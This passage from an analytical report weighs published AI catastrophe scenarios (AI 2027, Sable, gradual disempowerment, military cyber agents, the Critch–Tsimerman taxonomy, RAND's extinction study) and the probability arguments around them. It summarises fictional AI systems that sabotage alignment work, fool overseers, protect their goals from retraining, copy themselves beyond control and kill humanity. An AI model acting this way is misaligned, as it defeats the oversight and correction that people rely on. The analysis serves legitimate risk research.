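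π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*.

The smarter agent's speed advantage is its π divided by the other agent's. If nearly every hypothesis is useless, this approaches the ratio of the two β values, so an agent at 0.9 is at most nine times as fast as one at 0.1. If every hypothesis is productive, the smarter agent has no advantage. Intelligence affects which test the agent runs, not how long the test takes. Luuk made each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one. Even an agent that chose perfectly then needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

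This is a clear statement of Pinker's objection, but it isn't independent evidence for it. Luuk assumed that intelligence can't shorten a test, so the simulation was bound to show that slow tests slow everyone down. A better scientist may also design one experiment that replaces fifty, or find the answer in old data that others overlooked. Luuk himself says the limit is weak in purely digital work, where trial and error is fast, and when the dangerous machinery already exists behind minimal authorisation controls, so an intruder has little left to discover.

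The need for experiments therefore counts most against stories in which an AI system invents new physical technology within days, and much less against those in which it has years or uses existing weapons and networks. The argument from chess also does not require an all-knowing machine, because even the champion makes mistakes, though far fewer than the beginner.

### Chains and alternatives

A separate reason not to insist on a detailed scenario is that adding details makes it less likely to come true as written. Answering the six questions from the dam example would add such details. Suppose a scenario has eight independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A ninth such step lowers it to 13%.

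Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked others how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break with or without an invasion must be at least as likely as a break with one.

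Critics are right to be wary of persuasive scenarios, because they can still be improbable. Pinker complained in 2023 that people who fear AI reason by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). But a disaster can be likely even if every route to it is unlikely, so showing that each route is improbable isn't enough to dismiss the disaster. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

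In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) confuses the probability of one scenario with the probability that AI causes extinction in any way. He opens with the last scene of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He then says that this is no mere thought experiment, because Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Those figures cover every way in which AI might kill everyone, so they would hardly change even if the drone scene were extremely unlikely.

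Real steps and routes are rarely independent, and dependence can change the results a great deal. An AI system that has fooled one set of overseers can probably fool the next. If the first of the eight steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 56% chance. Dependence can also make the chain less likely. If the third step alarms people so much that each of the remaining five has only a 50% chance, the chance of the whole chain falls to about 2%.

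Combining the chances of several routes risks counting the same condition more than once. Suppose all ten routes require a superintelligence, which has a 10% chance of existing, and each route has a 20% chance if one exists. Each route then has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is about 9%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 10%. Most published routes to extinction by AI share a condition of this kind, so a long list of them is less alarming than it looks.

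### Two published versions

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known step-by-step argument in 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He argued for the danger in six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
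| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five figures by only ten percentage points and leaving the last alone is enough to give 12%. Pinker apparently calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points" (the phrase comes from a satirical post, Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*), and he could fairly say the same of any number in the table. The chain is still useful because a critic can point to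 the premise he rejects.

A chain can also mislead in the other direction. Anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability, especially if they forget to ask how likely each stage is once the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith limits the problem by keeping his premises broad, but this means he doesn't specify how humanity loses power in the fifth. In this report's terms, he wrote a threat model with probabilities attached, which a reader can assess without believing any particular story.

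Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who study catastrophic risks, used a fault tree to allow for alternative causes in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). Safety engineers use fault trees to work backwards from an accident to its causes. The accident goes at the top, and AND gates and OR gates connect it to the causes below. At an AND gate all the causes must occur together, and at an OR gate any one is enough. In a tree for the dam, an OR gate might join "flood" and "sabotage", and an AND gate below "flood" might join a great storm and a spillway too small for it.

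Barrett and Baum's fault tree concerns a superintelligence that arises when an AI system repeatedly improves itself. It includes features of the system and decisions by the people who develop and manage it, and it marks where people could intervene. Barrett and Baum left the probabilities for later work, but the tree's structure may be more useful for planning than a single number because it shows what preventing one cause would achieve. Preventing one cause blocks the whole branch if all the causes are required (an AND gate), but closes only one route if any of them is enough (an OR gate).

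### Why so few people wrote scenarios

In a 2021 online question session, somebody asked Christiano why people had written so little about concrete ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe. He wasn't sure, but he guessed at several reasons. Any concrete story is almost certain to be wrong, so people retreat to vaguer ones. A reader with the right background will spot the mistakes, which is demoralising, and others may treat those mistakes as proof that the whole worry is silly. A good story also takes a long time to write, and it isn't clear what anyone would do with it. Many people interested in the subject also expected AI to advance so suddenly that there wasn't much of a story to tell.

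Only the first of these guesses follows from the arithmetic. The others are about incentives and effort, and they suggest that scenarios were scarce in 2021 partly because few people were willing to write them. This weakens both the inference that nobody could write one and the excuse that the task is impossible in principle. Despite Christiano's doubt about what a story is for, a detailed one is useful because it gives critics a specific step to attack, even if its author expects parts of it to be wrong.

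### Asking the sceptics for a story

In *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal Philosophy of AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI, rather than how AI could destroy it. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the premises is false. They find four main ways a premise could be false, and raise a difficulty for each.

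| Survival story | What saves humanity | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Progress has been fast, with a great deal of talent and money behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country would have to agree while each has an interest in continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us | Resources are scarce, and people will try to control the systems, so goals may conflict |
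| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards |

Cappelen and colleagues say that this puts the burden of proof on sceptics. They argue that stories of survival, once somebody writes them down, are just as speculative as stories of destruction, where that objection comes naturally.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, only one of which has to hold. Destruction then requires all four to fail, so the same multiplication of probabilities that made detailed doom stories unlikely now supports the optimist. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 70% per layer it is under 1%, and at 90% it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence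 to rule out any significant risk. That is convincing for a risk of several per cent, but less so for a risk of 1%, because 70% confidence in each layer isn't obviously unreasonable.

A sceptic can't simply assume that the layers fail separately, though. If a ban fails because countries are racing each other, the same race leaves less time for alignment research and careful oversight, so one cause weakens three of the four layers.

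The paper partly shifts the burden of proof onto sceptics. Asking them for a survival story is fair only if there is some reason to believe the two premises. Otherwise, anyone could imagine a catastrophe and demand that everyone else explain why it won't happen. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. AI sceptics have no observation that reassuring, but they do have specific arguments, such as Pinker's about experiments, and they may reject the second premise outright.

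The two sides also need to meet the same standard of detail. "Scientific barriers will stop it" is one sentence, with no order of events and no account of what could go wrong. Anyone who accepts it as a story of survival can't reject a one-sentence story of destruction for being vague. Cappelen and colleagues also define survival strictly. They look ahead a few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a lasting loss of autonomy as failure, along with extinction. Someone who says only that AI won't kill everyone this century hasn't argued for survival in that sense, and may not have meant to.

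Sceptics disagree about which layer of protection will hold, and this matters a good deal when setting a research budget, because research might settle the question. The same disagreement isn't enough to support a ban, because the government proposing it still has to explain why the danger is likely enough to justify stopping everyone else.

### What the argument cannot do

Even if the chess analogy is sound, it assumes that the opponent already exists. Whether such an opponent will exist, and how soon, is a separate dispute. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people tend to hold together: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very fast. Each claim is about both direction and speed, so a person can accept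 the direction but doubt the speed.

The evidence on that timetable is mixed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the writer Ramez Naam that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, with diminishing returns. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guesses in a report on Anthropic's internal work that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration there. Neither source covers what a superintelligence would want.

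Superior ability doesn't show that a system is hostile either. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual argument and seeing how much more plausible it becomes, since a system that can design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. That is a fair point about ability, but it doesn't show that the kind use is more likely. The worried side fears a system that is indifferent to people and needs the same things they do. They have to support that fear with evidence about how training shapes an AI system's aims, which chess can't provide.

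The argument also gives very little help to anyone deciding how to spend money. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on thinking about ai risks concretely* quotes another writer's complaint that arguments like this show catastrophe to be conceivable without offering "action-relevant guidance". That writer concluded that we could wait for clearer signs. The post questions that conclusion but accepts most of the writer's other points.

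A beginner who learns that he will lose to a chess champion can infer only that he shouldn't play for high stakes, not which piece to defend. For AI, that means not building the system that would defeat us, a restriction that requires far more evidence than a research budget does. The survival stories are somewhat more useful. Someone who relies on oversight should pay for monitoring and accident prevention, while someone who relies on a ban should be ready to use the first serious accident to win support for one. But both need at least a rough account of how things would go wrong to decide what to monitor or which accidents to prepare for.

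## The catastrophe scenarios that have been written

Several people have published catastrophe scenarios since 2019, so a reader can check the factual half of the claim directly. The six questions from the dam example (system, motive, steps, failed defences, scale of harm and contrary evidence) are a reasonable way to do so. It also matters whether the writers intended a forecast or an illustration, because a wrong date is a much more serious fault in a forecast.

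### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It is probably the most detailed AI scenario anyone has written. The story starts in mid-2025, goes through 2027 month by month and ends in 2030. The team wrote it one period at a time, scrapped the result and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

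*AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess that aims for accuracy, but also calls the task impossible. Its writers trust their forecast much less after 2026, when AI starts to speed up AI research and past trends become a poor guide. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of the writers, said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one is worth having even if it is unlikely.

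In outline, this is what happens:

1. **AI speeds up AI research.** A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds models mainly to help its own researchers. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In February 2027 China steals a model called Agent-2, and the race gets tighter.
2. **People lose track of the work.** From March 2027 the models reason in long lists of numbers instead of English, so nobody can simply read what they are thinking. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human speed.
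3. **Agent-4 ends up with the wrong aims.** Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a few areas where researchers can check the answers, the training can't tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 comes out with a drive to keep doing research and gaining influence, and almost no concern for people.
4. **The safety team catches it, and the company carries on.** Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been using that thinking to sabotage them. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but the Chinese are only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.
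5. **Agent-4 designs its successor.** It builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising senior officials, who find it hard to work without it.
6. **AI gets factories and weapons.** Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is arming, and the Chinese AI does the same in Beijing. AI-run industrial zones are turning out a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the two systems negotiate a peace deal under which a single new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It serves neither country.
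7. **Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.** In mid-2030 people are in the way of its expansion, and it uses the engineered diseases and drones of the last scene that Pinker described.

In a second ending, the committee votes to slow down, and people stay in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either course.

AI 2027 is a step-by-step account of an AI catastrophe, with a named system, stated abilities and a dated order of events. It also explains why each defence fails, mostly because of human decisions. Monitoring raises the alarm, the press reports it and Congress sends subpoenas, but the people in charge are more afraid of losing to China than of their own model. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the outlook would be better if the systems that automate AI research still think mostly in readable English, because people would notice misalignment much more easily.

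The third step and the killing are weaker. The rest of the scenario depends on the third step, but Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus about what goals such systems would have, and they call their own account speculation. They describe the killing in a few sentences and don't explain how a dozen diseases would silently reach almost everyone on Earth, including people on remote islands.

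The second gap matters less than it seems, because by 2030 in the story Consensus-1 controls the factories, the armies and most of the politics, and could try something slower if the diseases failed. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, people last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. If they lost control permanently after that, the existential catastrophe happens two and a half years before the mass deaths. If a critic showed that the diseases wouldn't work, extinction would look less likely, but the loss of control would not.

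### How the 2025 predictions turned out

Because the story has dates, people can check it. Its writers checked its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% depends on how one averages. Averages over categories of prediction came out between 58% and 66%. The mean over individual predictions was 75%, but the AI Futures Project trusts that less because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The individual results were mixed:

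| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top American companies |

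At 65% of the original pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from here, which shifts those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, although they published the spreadsheet and admitted an error in an earlier graph. The bigger limitation is that nothing in the 2025 part of the story kills anyone or takes control of anything. The grades are decent evidence that Kokotajlo and colleagues understand the AI industry, but hardly any evidence about what goals Agent-4 would have or whether a committee would vote to keep it.

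### Would the defences stand still?

Most critics of *AI 2027* say that it moves too fast. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects instead that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in our buildings.

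He estimates how far precautions could slow the spread of the diseases. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing (so that infected people stay at home) by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others where nobody is immune, so transmission must fall by a factor of more than about 15 for an outbreak to die out. A factor of 18 would be enough, but with a factor of 10 each person would still infect 1.5 others. His claim therefore holds only towards the upper end of his range, and a designed disease might be worse than measles.

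Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence. An AI that already has a comfortable position has a reason not to attack if there is a good chance the attack would partly fail. He thinks software will also become much easier to defend, because developers with very capable bug-finding AI could fix flaws before releasing it. Against an extremely persuasive AI, people could have their own AI advisers.

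Buterin says all of this depends on the attacker not controlling the local authorities that run the defences, not being able to hack them all at once, and not having talked people out of defending themselves. In *AI 2027*, most of these conditions no longer hold by 2029, because the defences belong to governments that take the AI's advice. In a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said he would agree with Buterin about wearable protection against infection if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Another commenter suggested that misaligned systems could fail to produce a defence that would get in their way, or produce a bad one.

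Their underlying disagreement is about whether one system, or several with the same flaw, gets far ahead of everything else. The 2025 grades slightly support Buterin's view, because the top companies turned out to be closer together than in the scenario. But the same commenter pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data, and systems with the same flaw might not keep one another in check.

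### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company runs a new model, Sable, overnight on an enormous number of processors to work on unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable works out that further training could change its aims and finds a way to keep them. After the company deploys it, copies of Sable get onto computers outside the company's control. They obtain money and have people working for them, often without those people knowing whom they are working for. Sable still needs human labour, so it doesn't kill everyone immediately. It releases a disease that weakens humanity and makes it more dependent on AI for treatment and work. Everyone dies once Sable has become much more intelligent and can manage without people.

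The Sable story describes how an AI could gain power that nobody gives it, which *AI 2027* mostly leaves out. Governments hand Agent-5 its power, whereas Sable starts with very little and has to take what it needs. The two scenarios therefore call for different defences. Better security at the company might have stopped Sable, but it would not have changed the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*.

Reviewers, including some who share the underlying worry, were not very impressed by this illustration. Alexander, who agreed with much of the book, wrote in his 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten that this part read like needlessly dramatic science fiction. He also disliked how much of the plot depends on a new technique that makes Sable far more capable in one go. Clara Collier similarly complained in *Asterisk* that the argument relies on a sudden leap in ability, which the book does little to defend. Marcus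 found the extinction itself unconvincing.

Calling a scenario science fiction is a weak objection, since any account of a system that doesn't exist yet is fiction in some sense. The objection to Sable's sudden leap in ability is stronger. Nearly every defence in the story fails because nobody knows how capable Sable has become. If its abilities had grown over two years, with tests along the way, its makers would have had many more chances to notice.

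### Losing control slowly

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in 2019, when the best language models could barely write a coherent story. His scenario has no date or villain. It describes, in two parts, what he expected to happen if people failed to solve alignment.

In the first part, machine learning makes society very good at achieving whatever it can measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual safety, and a company can measure profit more easily than whether its customers are better off. As AI optimizes these measures harder, they become worse guides to what people care about. People gradually lose the ability to correct course because the systems that would help them are also optimizing for measures. In the second part, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, and they behave well because doing so gains them influence. Then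 a shock such as a war or a natural disaster causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people can't regain control.

Christiano explains the motive well, and also why the usual corrections stop working. He says much less about who dies or how. A reader could accept the whole first part and still imagine that it ends in a comfortable but badly run world.

Kulveit and colleagues developed a similar idea at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states, economies and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied. This could become an existential catastrophe even if no particular AI system goes wrong and there is no single breakthrough, because people might never get their influence back.

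On the second question this is one of the better accounts, because ordinary competition supplies the motive at every stage. The account is less clear about how anyone gets hurt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turned the economic part into a flowchart in which AI becomes widespread, takes over paid jobs, and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. An obvious defence is for governments to give people money, and the paper says that much of the protection would have to consist of meeting basic needs.

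In *AI 2027*, displaced workers get a luxurious basic income from politicians who take advice from AI, and people are so content that they stop worrying. Mass unemployment leads to complacency in this scenario but to hunger in the other. Each scenario needs its own version of this step to reach its ending, so neither outcome can be taken as obvious.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is harder to defend for a slow scenario than for a fast one. A takeover that lasts eighteen months spans only one or two elections, but during one that lasts thirty years, many people who have lost their jobs could vote to interrupt AI progress. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that votes count for less once the state no longer depends on voters, but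 this answers the objection only if the state stops depending on them before the backlash.

### Terrorists, armies and cyberweapons

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes short stories about misuse and conflict. In one, someone leaks a biotechnology company's AI model and terrorists use it to design a pathogen. In another, armies come to rely on AI advice and automated retaliation, and a conflict escalates faster than anyone can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the stories as hypothetical and deliberately kept the terrorism one vague to avoid inspiring anyone.

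That was responsible of them, but it makes published misuse stories harder to judge. Xing wants to know how a weapon-maker would get past the controls that work today, and a writer who knew the answer would have good reason not to print it. When a story has a gap, outsiders can't easily tell whether the writer doesn't know how to fill it or chose not to.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), both at the Australian National University, tried to be more specific in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They complain that Hendrycks and colleagues' account of loss of control is only a general conjecture about a superintelligence deceiving people. They also made the complaint about missing "action-relevant guidance", but they don't want to wait for clearer signs. They worry that vague accounts lead people to conclude that society can wait.

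In their own scenario, which does not require superintelligence, a government builds an AI agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself. The government aims it at power, water and fuel because threatening those gives it leverage over an enemy. A weaker country may also want a system that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its leadership. Governments afraid of falling behind deploy such agents before testing them properly. One then gets out of control, either after a deployment goes wrong or by escaping during development. It copies itself onto so many computers in so many countries that nobody can be sure of having removed every copy.

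Dubber and Lazar contrast this with a rogue tank or drone, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. They find AI tools that help with each stage of a cyberattack. The weakest point in mid-2025 was the last stage, in which the agent has to decide for itself what to do with its access. There was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, but Dubber and Lazar thought fitting the parts together would be far easier than building a superintelligence.

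They also answer three objections, which few scenario writers do:

- **The agent would be too fragile.** The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt, and computer networks are tidier than the physical world because their messages follow fixed formats.
- **Defenders would notice something so large.** Thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big organisations without anyone detecting it in time.
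- **Governments could ban it.** A ban would be hard to verify, since a state that reveals its cyberweapons makes them useless, and stolen code spreads in a way that uranium doesn't.

These are respectable answers about the defences of computer networks, but Dubber and Lazar give less detail about harm outside those networks. Their worked example is an attack on a country's electoral records, which would be serious but wouldn't kill anyone. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, is near the bottom of their scale of catastrophe. To kill that many people, a rogue agent would have to cut off water or electricity over a large enough area, and for long enough, that people died before engineers could restore it by hand. Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how long that would take or how many people would die.

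### Five ways to kill everyone

Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for people who ask "But how?" *Omnicide* is their word for the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort omnicides by who intended them, which could be a state, another institution, some individuals, the AI itself or nobody. They offer one story for each case and call these stories possibilities, not predictions.

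The five categories cover everything, but only because of how Critch and Tsimerman define them. One could likewise sort all dam failures into intended and unintended ones without learning whether a particular dam is safe. Any case that the danger is real therefore has to rest on the stories, which vary a good deal.

- **Nobody intends it.** Robots win legal rights, then votes, and come to dominate the economy. Covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, and people starve. This puts dates and a death toll on something like gradual disempowerment. The difficult part is why voters who were still a majority kept giving their power away.
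- **States.** Governments program drone fleets to respond automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Each response crosses another line, until a world war kills almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why it would also kill people in countries that stayed out.
- **Institutions.** A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain with it. The bargaining fails. This has a believable motive, since the company is desperate and not trying to end the world, but the deaths take a single sentence.
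- **Individuals.** Terrorists rehearse an attack in a simulated world until it works, then carry it out. Critch and Tsimerman leave the attack itself completely blank. They also need a simulation good enough to remove the surprises, and the trouble with simulating a virus in a human body applies here too.
- **The AI.** A social media system bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a more capable AI. Together the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and win a war with the help of human allies. They kill the survivors only after they have built an economy that runs without people.

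The last story is the most complete of the five. It also addresses Richards and colleagues' point that an AI can't safely get rid of the people who supply its power and repairs, because the AI waits until it no longer needs them. Some of the early steps in the stories have checkable dates. In the unintentional story, for example, humanoid robots start to become common on city streets in 2027. But Critch and Tsimerman never say which failed prediction would make them give up a story, and they would hardly have to, since they offer the stories only as possibilities.

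According to a summary in the Indian newspaper *Free Press Journal*, Walsh ranks five scenarios from least to most plausible: a superintelligence whose methods nobody can foresee, the paperclip machine, an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war that AI helps to start, and a society that slowly breaks down. In the nuclear case, AI might get into command systems or produce false intelligence that leads a military to a terrible decision. Walsh thinks today's arsenals could kill about half of humanity, mostly through famine in the nuclear winter that followed. This is a clear route to catastrophe, though he doesn't claim it would cause extinction.

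In Walsh's favourite scenario, mass job losses, misinformation, political polarisation and artificial companions gradually wear society down until it can't sustain itself. This may well be the most plausible of the five, but it lacks an order of events and an explanation of why people fail to respond. Walsh's order is therefore not a ranking of how well anyone has worked the scenarios out.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 preprint, Mikołaj Sienicki, of the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology in Warsaw, and Krzysztof Sienicki list what any story of AI eliminating humanity must explain, rather than telling one detailed story or estimating a probability. In any such story, something goes wrong, it has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then survival or recovery fails as well.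 They write that each transition needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one doesn't carry over to the next.

They also define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where *t* is time. If the first quantity grows faster than the second, the gap widens. The Sienickis admit that nobody has an agreed way to measure either one, so the equation adds little to the sentence it stands for. Their list is more useful. It separates the failure to stop a disaster from the failure to survive it, which most scenario writers run together. People live in very different places and circumstances, and someone who claims extinction has to explain why none of them adapts. As a preprint with no scenario in it, the paper is a checklist for other people's stories and doesn't count as evidence that a good one exists.

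### The scenarios side by side

The table grades each account on the six questions. "Full" means the writers give an answer specific enough for a critic to attack, whether or not it is convincing. "Partial" means they answer in general terms or only for some of the steps. Other readers might grade a few entries one level higher or lower.

| Scenario | System | Motive or director | Order of steps | Why defences fail | How harm reaches its scale | What would count against it |
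|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Sable | Full | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Thin |
| Christiano (2019) | Thin | Full | Partial | Partial | Thin | Thin |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Thin | Full | Partial | Partial | Thin | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, terrorism story | Partial | Full | Partial | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| Dubber and Lazar | Full | Full | Full | Full | Thin | Partial |
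| Critch and Tsimerman, AI story | Partial | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Thin |
| Critch and Tsimerman, terrorist story | Partial | Full | Thin | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| Walsh, society comes apart | Thin | Partial | Thin | Thin | Thin | Thin |

*AI 2027* describes a concrete AI catastrophe, and Dubber and Lazar come close to describing one with much less advanced technology. There are concrete scenarios for extinction too, if "concrete" only requires an ordered account with actors, steps and failing defences. The most detailed scenarios involve takeover by a misaligned system. The slow scenarios explain their causes well but have few definite events, and the published misuse stories are short, partly because their writers don't want to help anyone cause harm.

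A narrower version of the claim is still true, because writers explain how people would die less well than anything else. They can usually explain why a system or a government would do something dangerous, and the best of them can explain why nobody stops it, but they cover the deaths in a sentence or two. In the takeover stories this is partly a choice, since people who have lost control of everything can't prevent what comes next. That reason doesn't apply to Dubber and Lazar's scenario, in which people still run the hospitals and the waterworks. None of these writers has given a detailed answer to sceptics like Marcus, who asks how an AI would kill every last person. The RAND researchers started from that question.

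## RAND's attempt to describe an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a project on how AI could kill everyone, a step that scenario writers hurry past. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and in May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The team tried to write an extinction scenario themselves, expecting to fail. Few works test the claim that no one has described a concrete AI catastrophe as directly.

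By Vermeer's own account in Scientific American, RAND's project consisted of three people working through how an AI might exploit three known dangers. That is more modest than the set of wargames and simulations described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The work is careful argument with some arithmetic, not an experiment.

### What the team asked

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario "in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". One such scenario would disprove this. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They preferred testing this hypothesis to estimating a probability. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0 and 10%, and the team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy.

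RAND's researchers counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation wasn't enough. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. This avoids the dispute over what aims training gives an AI system, which was the weakest step in *AI 2027*. Showing that an AI couldn't kill everyone would be reassuring whatever one thinks about its aims, but if it could, we still wouldn't know how likely it was to try.

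The RAND researchers chose nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change as the means of killing because people commonly regard all three as threats to human survival. For climate change, they looked mainly at malicious geoengineering, the deliberate heating of the planet.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team supposed that an AI could launch every one, and concluded that some people would most likely survive. There are too many people in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Even the largest fires the warheads could start would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

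An AI would first have to bring about a launch, and the RAND researchers considered three ways this might happen:

- A government puts AI into its chain of nuclear decisions.
- An AI deceives the people who can order a strike, either with political messages that make an attack seem necessary or with falsified technical data.
- An AI gains unauthorised control of the weapons through computer networks.

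According to the Los Angeles Times, the report says that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch "at present", but that this could change if governments bring AI into the decision chain or AI gets into the systems without permission. The researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

The nuclear finding applies only to existing arsenals. At a RAND panel covered by The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, said that today's weapons probably could not cause human extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might, "if it really wanted to". The finding could therefore stop being true if arsenals grow or safeguards weaken.

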